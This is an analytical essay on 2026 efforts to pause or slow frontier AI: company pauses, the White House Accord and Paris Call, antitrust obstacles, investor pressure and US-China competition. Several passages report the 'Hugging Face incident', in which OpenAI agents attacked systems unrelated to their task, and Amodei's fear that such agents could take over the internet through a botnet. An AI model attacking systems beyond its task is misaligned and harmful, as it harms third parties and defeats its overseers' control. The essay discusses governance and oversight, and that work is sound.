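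The LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) warns that a pause could accidentally end AI progress. It argues that recent progress depends on huge investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of the markets. If a pause broke the momentum, investors would leave, and AI would improve only as fast as chips did. The writer considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because without it everyone alive will die anyway.

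In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds this fear hard to understand. She compares it to that of a person on fire who does not want anyone to put out the flames, in case he can never get warm again. She thinks that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it and are very likely to restart. She seems right that a pause would not be permanent, since the knowledge and many of the chips would survive a crash, though a slump of several years is easier to imagine. But one company's pause would leave its rivals' investment in place, so the fear applies mainly to the global pause that Alexander prefers. Anthropic's shares also rose after it delayed its next model, which suggests that investors can tolerate a short wait.

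### Would anyone follow?

The dispute is about whether rivals and governments would change what they do if a leading AI company visibly stopped. *a frontier ai company should shut down*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they would. It says politicians would have to take notice if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars announced that its product might cause human extinction and that nobody knew how to make it safe. It also argues that a company is more believable if it gives up its own business than if it signs a statement and keeps selling its product.

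Irving also thinks that fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and political leaders, could slow frontier AI if they agreed to. But he said the company heads "only want to do the non-unilateral things".

Some of the strongest supporters of a global halt doubt that one company could do much. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and its investor Microsoft would resist and might well replace him. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over a different matter in November 2023, and pressure from staff and Microsoft brought him back within five days. Pausing for a few months would be easier for him, as OpenAI's own halts showed on a smaller scale.

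Those halts are weak evidence about whether rivals would follow, because they were brief, OpenAI announced them late, and Anthropic had incidents of its own to deal with. OpenAI also presented them as a way to improve its safeguards before continuing. A company that wanted to persuade governments to act would have to say that it feared the next model itself. The Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1958 is more encouraging, because the Americans and British kept testing at first but joined a moratorium within seven months. However, they could detect most Soviet tests, and the Americans were ahead.

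A limited pause by the leading company is a better bargaining move than a permanent one. If the leader will resume in two months unless its rivals stop, they can keep it paused by pausing too, but if it has promised never to resume, they gain nothing more from it by stopping. A limited pause can also tempt an ambitious rival to keep training, since a company six weeks behind could draw level during a six-week pause. That company would join the pause only if it feared the race more than it wanted to catch up, like a player in a stag hunt, who prefers to cooperate if the others do.

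A leading company that paused would lose at most about as much time as the pause lasted, unless its rivals' tools had improved sharply in the meantime. If it had a three-month lead, a six-week pause would leave it with half. Under Plan C, the company would spend those weeks anyway, but later, working on a more capable system. Waiting lets researchers study the model that actually worries them. Pausing earlier gives other companies and governments time to respond, and lets the staff who move to alignment start sooner. No leading company has yet tried such a pause, so estimates of its effect on rivals are mostly guesses, which a six-week pause could test.

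### Employees who quit

For employees, stopping alone means resigning. Alexander fears that if worried people leave, the companies will become less careful. Mowshowitz thinks that leaving and raising the alarm obviously works.

Irving takes a position between them. He told Reed that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or non-profits, because companies already employ a lot of them and each extra one adds less. He expects a company would partly make up for losing a researcher, even one who feels irreplaceable because nobody else is pursuing the same project. He also said it would probably be bad if all of them left at once. His argument applies even if a resignation gets no publicity.

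History suggests that the other argument depends heavily on publicity. Joseph Rotblat hid his reasons when he left Los Alamos, and almost all his colleagues stayed. He had more influence later, through decades of open campaigning against nuclear weapons. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, drew worldwide attention when he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo was much less famous when he left OpenAI in 2024. A year later he and co-authors including Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, which forecast a dangerous race and reached senior American politicians.

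The national press also covered Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 and his complaint that people there felt "locked in a race". Any change in policy is hard to attribute to him. OpenAI paused training that month after incidents of its own, and Amodei cited security and alignment when he delayed Anthropic's next model in November. Coxon may have influenced colleagues or officials in ways that nobody has recorded. His case shows that a resigning researcher can get public attention, but Mowshowitz claims more than that.

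Many who share his worries have stayed. A company that cannot easily replace its researchers has to care what they think, and they can use that influence only while they might still leave. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* spoke up without resigning, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it too. If a large group of employees said publicly that they would stop work on a particular training run unless it met a stated safety standard, they could put more pressure on a company than a few resignations do, and Plan C would keep the people it needs.

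## The attempt at a joint slowdown by American companies

By the middle of September 2026, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had all endorsed a joint slowdown by the leading American AI companies. At the end of the month their companies signed a safety agreement with President Trump, but it did not require any of them to slow down.

| Date in 2026 | Step | What it bound anyone to do |
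|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic's call for an option to pause | Anthropic: study ways to verify a pause and organise discussions |
| 14 July | Hassabis's proposal for a standards body | Nothing |
| Late July | Statement by AI company employees | Nothing |
| 12 September | Amodei's three-step plan | Anthropic: admit embedded evaluators |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Six companies: set up four layers of controls and audits, and meet regularly |
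| 9 November | Paris Call | Ten companies and six countries: outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |

### From an option to a plan

According to Axios, Anthropic's June report made it the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of a pause, but did not ask for one. As a precedent for verifying a pause, they cited the 1987 treaty in which the superpowers gave up a whole class of missiles, but they warned that such inspection systems had taken decades to build. Anthropic promised to research ways of verifying a pause and to discuss them with policymakers, researchers and other companies. It also said it would expect to join a verified pause, but this was a prediction that nobody could hold it to.

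Amodei soon asked for the government to be able to stop dangerous systems, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June. Companies cannot arrange this among themselves.

Hassabis's essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an organisation that could make such decisions. AI companies would pay for it, technical experts would staff it and the US government would oversee it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026). It would examine frontier models before release and coordinate the industry's response to serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that this response could include slowing the whole industry down.

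FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. A firm generally has to join FINRA before it can sell securities to the public, and FINRA can fine or expel its members. Hassabis's organisation would need similar powers to restrain a company that disagreed with it, and making membership compulsory would probably require an act of Congress.

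The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, came about two weeks later. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down. The signers wanted the government to help develop tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask it to use those tools and made no promises about their own work. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further in a comment published with the statement, saying he would like companies to start designing mechanisms for a slowdown before the government got involved. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, warned that a badly designed scheme could make things worse.

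The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the objections that followed, including charges of naivety about China and the complaint that the industry was asking Washington to stop work "it could theoretically stop itself". The complaint is partly fair, because any company could have stopped its own training, though none could have set up inspections in another country.

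The employees had asked for a way to slow down in case it became necessary. In his September essay, Amodei said it was now necessary, because AI was increasingly being used to build AI and because of the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thought an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

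His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access close to an employee's, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify it.

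Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei called on governments to make other companies match it. The evaluators could check whether Anthropic was keeping its promises, but it had made no general promise about speed.

*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with Amodei within hours. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for new laws. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

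### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump met the companies' leaders at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and ordered federal agencies to use it the same day.) The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models agreed to four layers of control:

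1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

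The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and said it might "over time" make sense to turn the measures into law.

The Accord contains no limit on speed, no deadline and no penalty. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company can choose its own auditor and does not have to publish the results. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. The Accord does not require a company to stop training after a bad audit.

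The third layer is still a small success for Amodei. Seventeen days after he asked for outside evaluators in every frontier company, the heads of Meta and xAI had promised to let some in, though probably with much less access than he wanted. He told reporters the Accord was only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks seemed to regard the job as finished, and sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

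The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, added other governments but lost some of the companies. Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Shared alerts about serious incidents would be useful because companies can learn from each other's accidents, but The Next Web reported that this agreement also set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Amodei addressed speed again that month, proposing a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next one.

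### Competition law

Rivals who all wanted to slow down could normally sign a contract to do so, but American antitrust law exists largely to prevent such agreements between competitors. Two bakers, for example, would both earn more if they agreed to bake less bread and charge more for it. The law forbids that agreement, which keeps the bakers in a prisoner's dilemma and benefits their customers. If AI is as dangerous as the companies say, the public might gain from an agreement between them to slow down, but the law contains no exception for that case.

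Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn a few types, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could well see a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

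A court that did consider the justification might still reject it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court called this a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause intended to prevent a catastrophe, because most of the potential victims are not the companies' customers. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about the risk of years of litigation.

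The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a company that finds a dangerous capability in its model stops work on it, and others stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they sign a contract to stop together, the risk is high. In an intermediate version, each company makes a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This version is easier to defend than a joint contract, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

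The terms that make a pause more trustworthy also make it harder to defend in court. Favaro and Clark wanted fixed conditions, mutual checks and someone to settle disputes. Felstead points out that commitments, duties to notify and consequences for cheating are good evidence of an illegal agreement.

Six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, alleging an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the case rests on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. As evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, they cite Amodei's statement that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. They do not claim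 that the companies' safety concerns are false.

The plaintiffs have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Several executives praising the same idea in public is weak evidence of one, and OpenAI and Anthropic each had security problems that could explain why they stopped some training. Lehane's confirmation of private talks is more useful to the plaintiffs, depending on what the companies discussed. If the plaintiffs win, the court could award them three times their losses. If 50 million subscribers paid $20 a month and a year's slowdown made the service worth 5% less, they would lose $600 million and the award would be $1.8 billion. Companies worth more than a trillion dollars could pay that. The plaintiffs also want an injunction, which could end the cooperation.

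AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called it a "ruse".

Antitrust specialists have been nearly as unwelcoming. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, asked a panel of experts whether safety cooperation needed special protection. Most rejected an exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One recalled that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another thought a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety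 Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller similarly believes that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

They may well be right about joint testing and the sharing of research. Felstead (2025) worried in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action could deter even this work, and guidance would help to reduce that fear. It would help less with an agreement on speed. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not plan to challenge an arrangement, but state attorneys general and consumers can still sue, as consumers did in the September case.

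A law requiring companies to stop at certain levels of capability would largely remove the problem, because a company that obeys a legal order is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near future.

### Investors and outsiders

Anthropic's share sale also made an agreement harder. According to Basu's description of the leaked prospectus, the company set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company has reason to make both statements, since expected growth raises the share price and a clear warning makes it harder for disappointed investors to sue. But Anthropic would have had to tell investors about an open-ended promise to slow down, and many would probably have paid less for the shares.

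Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". This relieved one source of pressure, but private investors also want growth, and OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion from them at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Because the companies raise money at different times, a slowdown that suits one may come at a bad time for another.

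An agreement that leaves out some companies can gain no more time than its members' lead over the best outsider, unless that outsider depends on copying them. Suppose the members would reach a dangerous level of capability in 12 months at full speed, and the outsider would reach it in 16. If the members work at half speed, they will take 24 months, but the outsider will still take 16. The agreement delays the danger by four months, and a complete stop by the members would not delay it any longer.

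This is a serious problem for the second step of Amodei's plan. He wants an extra year or two, far more than the few months he thinks separate the leading American companies. The talks that Lehane confirmed involved OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so Meta or xAI could have cancelled most of the delay by continuing at full speed. The Accord includes both companies but doesn't limit the speed of AI development. Even a strict agreement among all the American companies would gain no more time than their lead over Chinese companies, unless Chinese progress depends heavily on American models.

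### The race to the top

Amodei has an older answer to the race argument, which he calls a "race to the top". He hopes to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and so get companies to compete on safety. If a careful company attracts more customers and better staff, its rivals have a selfish reason to copy it. The companies don't have to sign an agreement, so competition law is not an obstacle.

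There is some evidence for this idea. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind published a similar policy in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. Anthropic had shown what such a policy could look like, but it does not deserve all the credit, because governments had also been asking companies for them. The stricter monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer of 2026 is weaker evidence, because both had just suffered security incidents.

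But exceptions that apply when rivals are careless also spread, and Anthropic later dropped the most demanding part of its original policy, the promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. If the race to the top had worked for that promise, other companies would have adopted it and Anthropic would have had less reason to drop it.

The difference probably comes from who benefits. Customers will pay for a model that does not leak their data or delete their files, so a company can profit from preventing those accidents. They have less reason to pay a company extra for delaying a model that might have endangered everyone, since the delay protects them whether or not they are its customers. Publishing a policy costs little and improves a company's reputation, but stopping for several months is expensive. A race to the top can therefore spread precautions that are cheap and visible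 or that protect customers, but it is much less likely to produce a long pause.

Amodei seems to accept part of this. He wrote in September that full protection required "even more prudence" than investing in risk prevention, and that limits on speed needed coordination and, in some forms, government support. He still described his plan as a way to encourage a race to the top. His first step fits that description well, because one company can admit evaluators on its own and hope that others follow. The second and third steps were meant to achieve what the race to the top had not.

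### The critics

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, denies that there is a danger to coordinate against. Its co-founder Milton Mueller has argued that people wrongly attribute human desires to machines, and that greater intelligence would not give software unlimited power over the physical world. On this view, ordinary laws on security and liability are enough, and a slowdown would only delay useful products. The Hugging Face incident poses a problem for the first argument, since the agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack, whether or not they wanted anything in a human sense. It is less of a problem for the second, because the damage was small. Amodei's fear is about what more capable agents could do, so this one incident cannot settle whether he is right.

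A more common charge is that the leading companies want to protect their position. Trent says that pacing "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's warnings conveniently hurt his competitors. If every company slows down by the same amount, the leader keeps its lead, and small companies will find it harder than large ones to pay for audits and evaluators. Amodei presented coordination as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

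The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not explain all the support for a slowdown. The chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines signed the July statement, and Musk, whose company was not leading the race, supported Amodei's plan. They might have hoped to catch up during a slowdown, though not if every company had slowed equally. A policy that benefits Anthropic can also benefit the public. Governments could reduce the conflict of interest by applying the rules only to the most capable models, so that the leaders faced them first and newcomers avoided the cost of complying.

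In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but does not want him to decide the pace of frontier AI. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He argues, however, that Amodei puts his business ahead of that concern, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way, much as it did with its promise to pause.

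Karpf is especially critical of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks have to admit those supervisors and face penalties for breaking the rules. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning $80,000 would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with a possible future employer. If Anthropic or its funders paid the full salary, the evaluator would depend on them directly. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He also quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says that METR, the evaluator Amodei named, has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

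Evaluators without legal powers can still find problems that companies miss, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. But they depended on OpenAI to give them access and could not force it to fix what they found. Karpf wants government enforcement, which puts him closer to Amodei than his article suggests. Amodei wants governments to require evaluators at the other frontier companies, and in June he asked for a government power to block dangerous systems. The two mainly disagree about who should write the rules. Karpf thinks Anthropic supports only regulation that would give it an advantage.

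A company's lobbying is better evidence of what it wants than its stated aims. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, who says that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI, which had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. In September OpenAI signed the Accord, which includes voluntary outside audits. A company can have honest reasons to accept an audit but oppose a particular bill, such as wanting to avoid different rules in every state. But a company that fears losing ground to less careful rivals should usually prefer a mandatory audit, because its rivals would have to pay for it too.

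## The United States and China

A US law could make all American AI companies slow down together, but it could not bind Chinese companies, so opponents of a slowdown rest much of their case on China. They assume that China wants to build the same systems, that it is close enough to build them first if the United States slows down, and that its leaders would not slow down too. Some of these assumptions have better evidence than others.

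### What China is trying to build

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Some Chinese companies certainly want to build it. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has called AGI his company's goal, and Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence. The government's aims are less clear. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

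Most Chinese policy since then has focused on using AI. In April 2025, China's president, Xi Jinping, told the Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan sets no date for AGI. Also in August, Eric Schmidt, who had co-written the MAIM proposal a few months earlier, and Selina Xu argued in the New York Times that China was much less concerned with surpassing human intelligence than with using the technology it already had.

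William Hannas and his colleagues at Georgetown University take a position between these two. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), they found that many Chinese scientists doubt that chatbots alone will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the state also supports other routes, such as robotics and systems modelled on the brain. If Hannas and his colleagues are right, China may want AGI without copying the American approach, and Americans who judge its intentions by its chatbots could miss this.

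Spending gives some indication of priorities. Alibaba's $53 billion was for three years, and Amazon alone made more capital investment than that in 2025. The Communist Party also has its own reasons for caution. *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) points out that China has some of the world's tightest rules on AI, and that its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, argued in September 2026 that AI threatens party rule. Most of the rules deal with matters such as deepfakes and child protection, so they are weak evidence that Beijing fears losing control of a superintelligence, but better evidence that it could restrain its companies if it wanted to.

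The Chinese government seems to want useful applications above all. Some Chinese companies want AGI, but they have far less money and computing power than their American rivals. This could change quickly, and outsiders might not notice at first. But Americans were similarly uncertain about the German atomic bomb program and the missile gap with the Soviet Union, and both times they wrongly assumed the worst.

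### The size of the American lead

The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so they exclude any that companies in either country are keeping private.

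Abiri cites a more dramatic figure from Stanford University's AI Index, in which the performance gap between US and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The index compares ratings from a website where users vote for the better of two answers. The gap did narrow between early 2024 and early 2025, but the percentages mean little because the ratings' zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentages without changing which model users prefer.

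The US lead looks much larger when measured by computing capacity. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Hyams cites another Epoch estimate, that Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. That figure excludes the chips they rent in other countries.

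If nothing else differed, a training run that took three months at Colossus 2 would take about three and a half years at the site in Inner Mongolia. Better algorithms reduce this difference over time. But even if they cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a developer with 7% of its rival's compute would need nearly two and a half years to match what the rival can do today.

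The measured gap between models is much smaller, probably for several reasons. American companies use many of their chips to serve customers rather than to train models. Ideas spread through published research and models that anyone can download. Chinese companies also train models on the answers of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. Hyams, who sits on the board of a group that campaigns for AI rules, concludes that Chinese companies "advance primarily at the pace of U.S. companies" and would probably slow down if the Americans did.

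### How much time a lead buys

A country that slows down alone can delay the danger by no more than its lead. The same limit applies to a group of companies that slows down without one of its rivals. If China kept up its present pace, a seven-month lead would allow the United States up to seven months of delay, which it could use all at once or gradually.

The lead lasts longer if Chinese companies depend on American models. The table shows how many months an American pause could last before China drew level, for the range of leads that Epoch found:

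| American lead | Chinese progress at full pace | Chinese progress at half pace | Chinese progress at a quarter of its pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 7 months | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| 14 months | 14 | 28 | 56 |

Amodei wanted an extra year or two for safety research. With a seven-month lead, the United States could get one year on its own only if Chinese progress slowed by about 40%, and it would have no lead left at the end. Getting the many years that Lifland thinks necessary would require China's cooperation. Nobody has measured how much Chinese companies would slow down if American ones did. Distillation helps a follower catch up but not overtake, so Chinese companies would probably slow most towards the end, after they had learned what they could from the last American models.

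A pause in training would also leave American companies with their chips. They could restart with far more computing power than their Chinese rivals and might regain a lost lead, provided China had not done anything irreversible in the meantime. Recursive self-improvement makes this less reassuring, because a rival that caught up at the wrong moment might pull ahead quickly. A cautious government would keep part of its lead in reserve, particularly when estimates of the lead range from four to 14 months.

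### Chip controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. A company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer customers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. This is probably the best evidence that the controls work, since he had nothing to gain from overstating their effect.

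The controls have also given China a strong reason to make its own chips. In December 2025, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, its second-best type of chip. Almost a year later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" because the Chinese were trying to build up their own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right, the controls will lengthen the American lead for some time, but if Huawei catches up sooner, the controls will have helped create a competitor that American officials cannot cut off.

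Hyams thinks officials who really feared China would not sell it any AI chips. Selling some does look inconsistent, but one argument for it is that Chinese companies have less reason to pay for Huawei's research if they can buy from Nvidia. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to tighten the rules again. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres, which Chinese companies could use without importing them.

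The controls look to Beijing like an attempt to keep China behind permanently. Xi seemed to have them in mind when he told Trump in September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". They also affect how Chinese officials hear American proposals to slow down, because if both countries slowed by the same proportion while the controls stayed in place, China would be agreeing to remain second. The test moratorium put the Soviet Union in a similar position by preserving an American lead, and the Soviet Union was the first to resume testing.

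China has begun to draft its own AI export controls. A draft list published on 16 October 2026 would restrict the export of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the rules would apply to companies that deploy restricted models overseas but not to foreigners who use Chinese AI through websites or apps. They would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. ChinaTalk reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

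The exemption for open-source models fits the view that Beijing cares most about applications. A government that believed a few months' lead in AI would be decisive probably wouldn't let its companies give their best models away. But a country that is behind has other reasons to allow this, since free models win users and reduce what rivals can charge. The draft does show that Beijing has started to consider some of its AI worth withholding.

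Whether the export controls are worth the distrust they cause depends on whether China might agree to slow down. If it never will, the United States needs as long a lead as it can get, because that lead is the only time it will have to work on safety. If an agreement is possible, the controls make it harder to reach, but relaxing them is also one of the few things Washington could offer in return for Chinese restraint.

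### Two readings of DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It performed about as well as o1, a recent OpenAI model that reasoned through problems step by step, and many Americans concluded that China had caught up. Trump called the release a "wake-up call". Amodei cited it as a reason to tighten the chip controls, though he also thought that DeepSeek's progress was in line with the rest of the industry's. OpenAI said that DeepSeek had built R1 partly by distilling an OpenAI model, but did not publish its evidence.

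People who wanted to race harder reasoned that a close rival was more likely to win and that losing would be a disaster. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same premises. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles away, might reasonably run, but two runners who start level should agree to call off the race.

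Suppose winning the AI race is worth 100 to a country, losing it is worth −200, and a truce is worth 0. A country with a 95% chance of winning expects 85 from racing, so it has no reason to want a truce. A country with an even chance expects −50, so it should prefer a truce. The break-even point is a two-thirds chance of winning. A closer race therefore makes a truce more attractive to the leader, as long as losing would hurt it more than winning would help.

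Goldstein and Salib also consider the objection that AI may be a race with momentum, in which each step ahead is worth more than the last because better AI helps to build better AI. They reply that this gives a country that is far ahead a reason to keep racing, but that when two countries are level, each investment gains little and the other side can cancel it by investing as much.

Their argument is a good answer to people who treat China's progress as an obvious reason to speed up, but it depends on each country being able to see that the other has stopped. If one keeps racing, the other has to race too, and hesitation is more damaging when they start level. Goldstein and Salib suggest a joint American and Chinese laboratory, which would give both countries the best systems at the same time. They admit that each country would worry that the other was racing in secret, and argue that only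 the very best systems would need to be transparent.

A country that is far ahead can therefore slow down alone without losing its lead, but it has less reason to bargain with its rival. As the lead shrinks, the country gains more from a bargain but has less time to reach one. Chip controls that lengthen the American lead make it more practical for the United States to slow down alone, but they may also persuade American officials that they do not need an agreement.

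### The two governments begin to talk

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate change, while the Americans saw them as a specialised channel for managing risks. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks did not continue after the change of American president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the Lima agreement as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

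Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xiao Qian, who helps run a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao argued that practical cooperation should go on alongside competition.

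The campaign for a slowdown peaked a few weeks before the next meeting. Trump opposed it. The United States was "leading China on AI", he told reporters, "and, frankly, I want to keep it that way", according to TechRadar's feature on *Pacing the Frontier*. He added that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the country would not be "putting on brakes". Chinese officials were just as hostile, calling the campaign "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had given them some cause, because his essay calling for a slowdown also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world.

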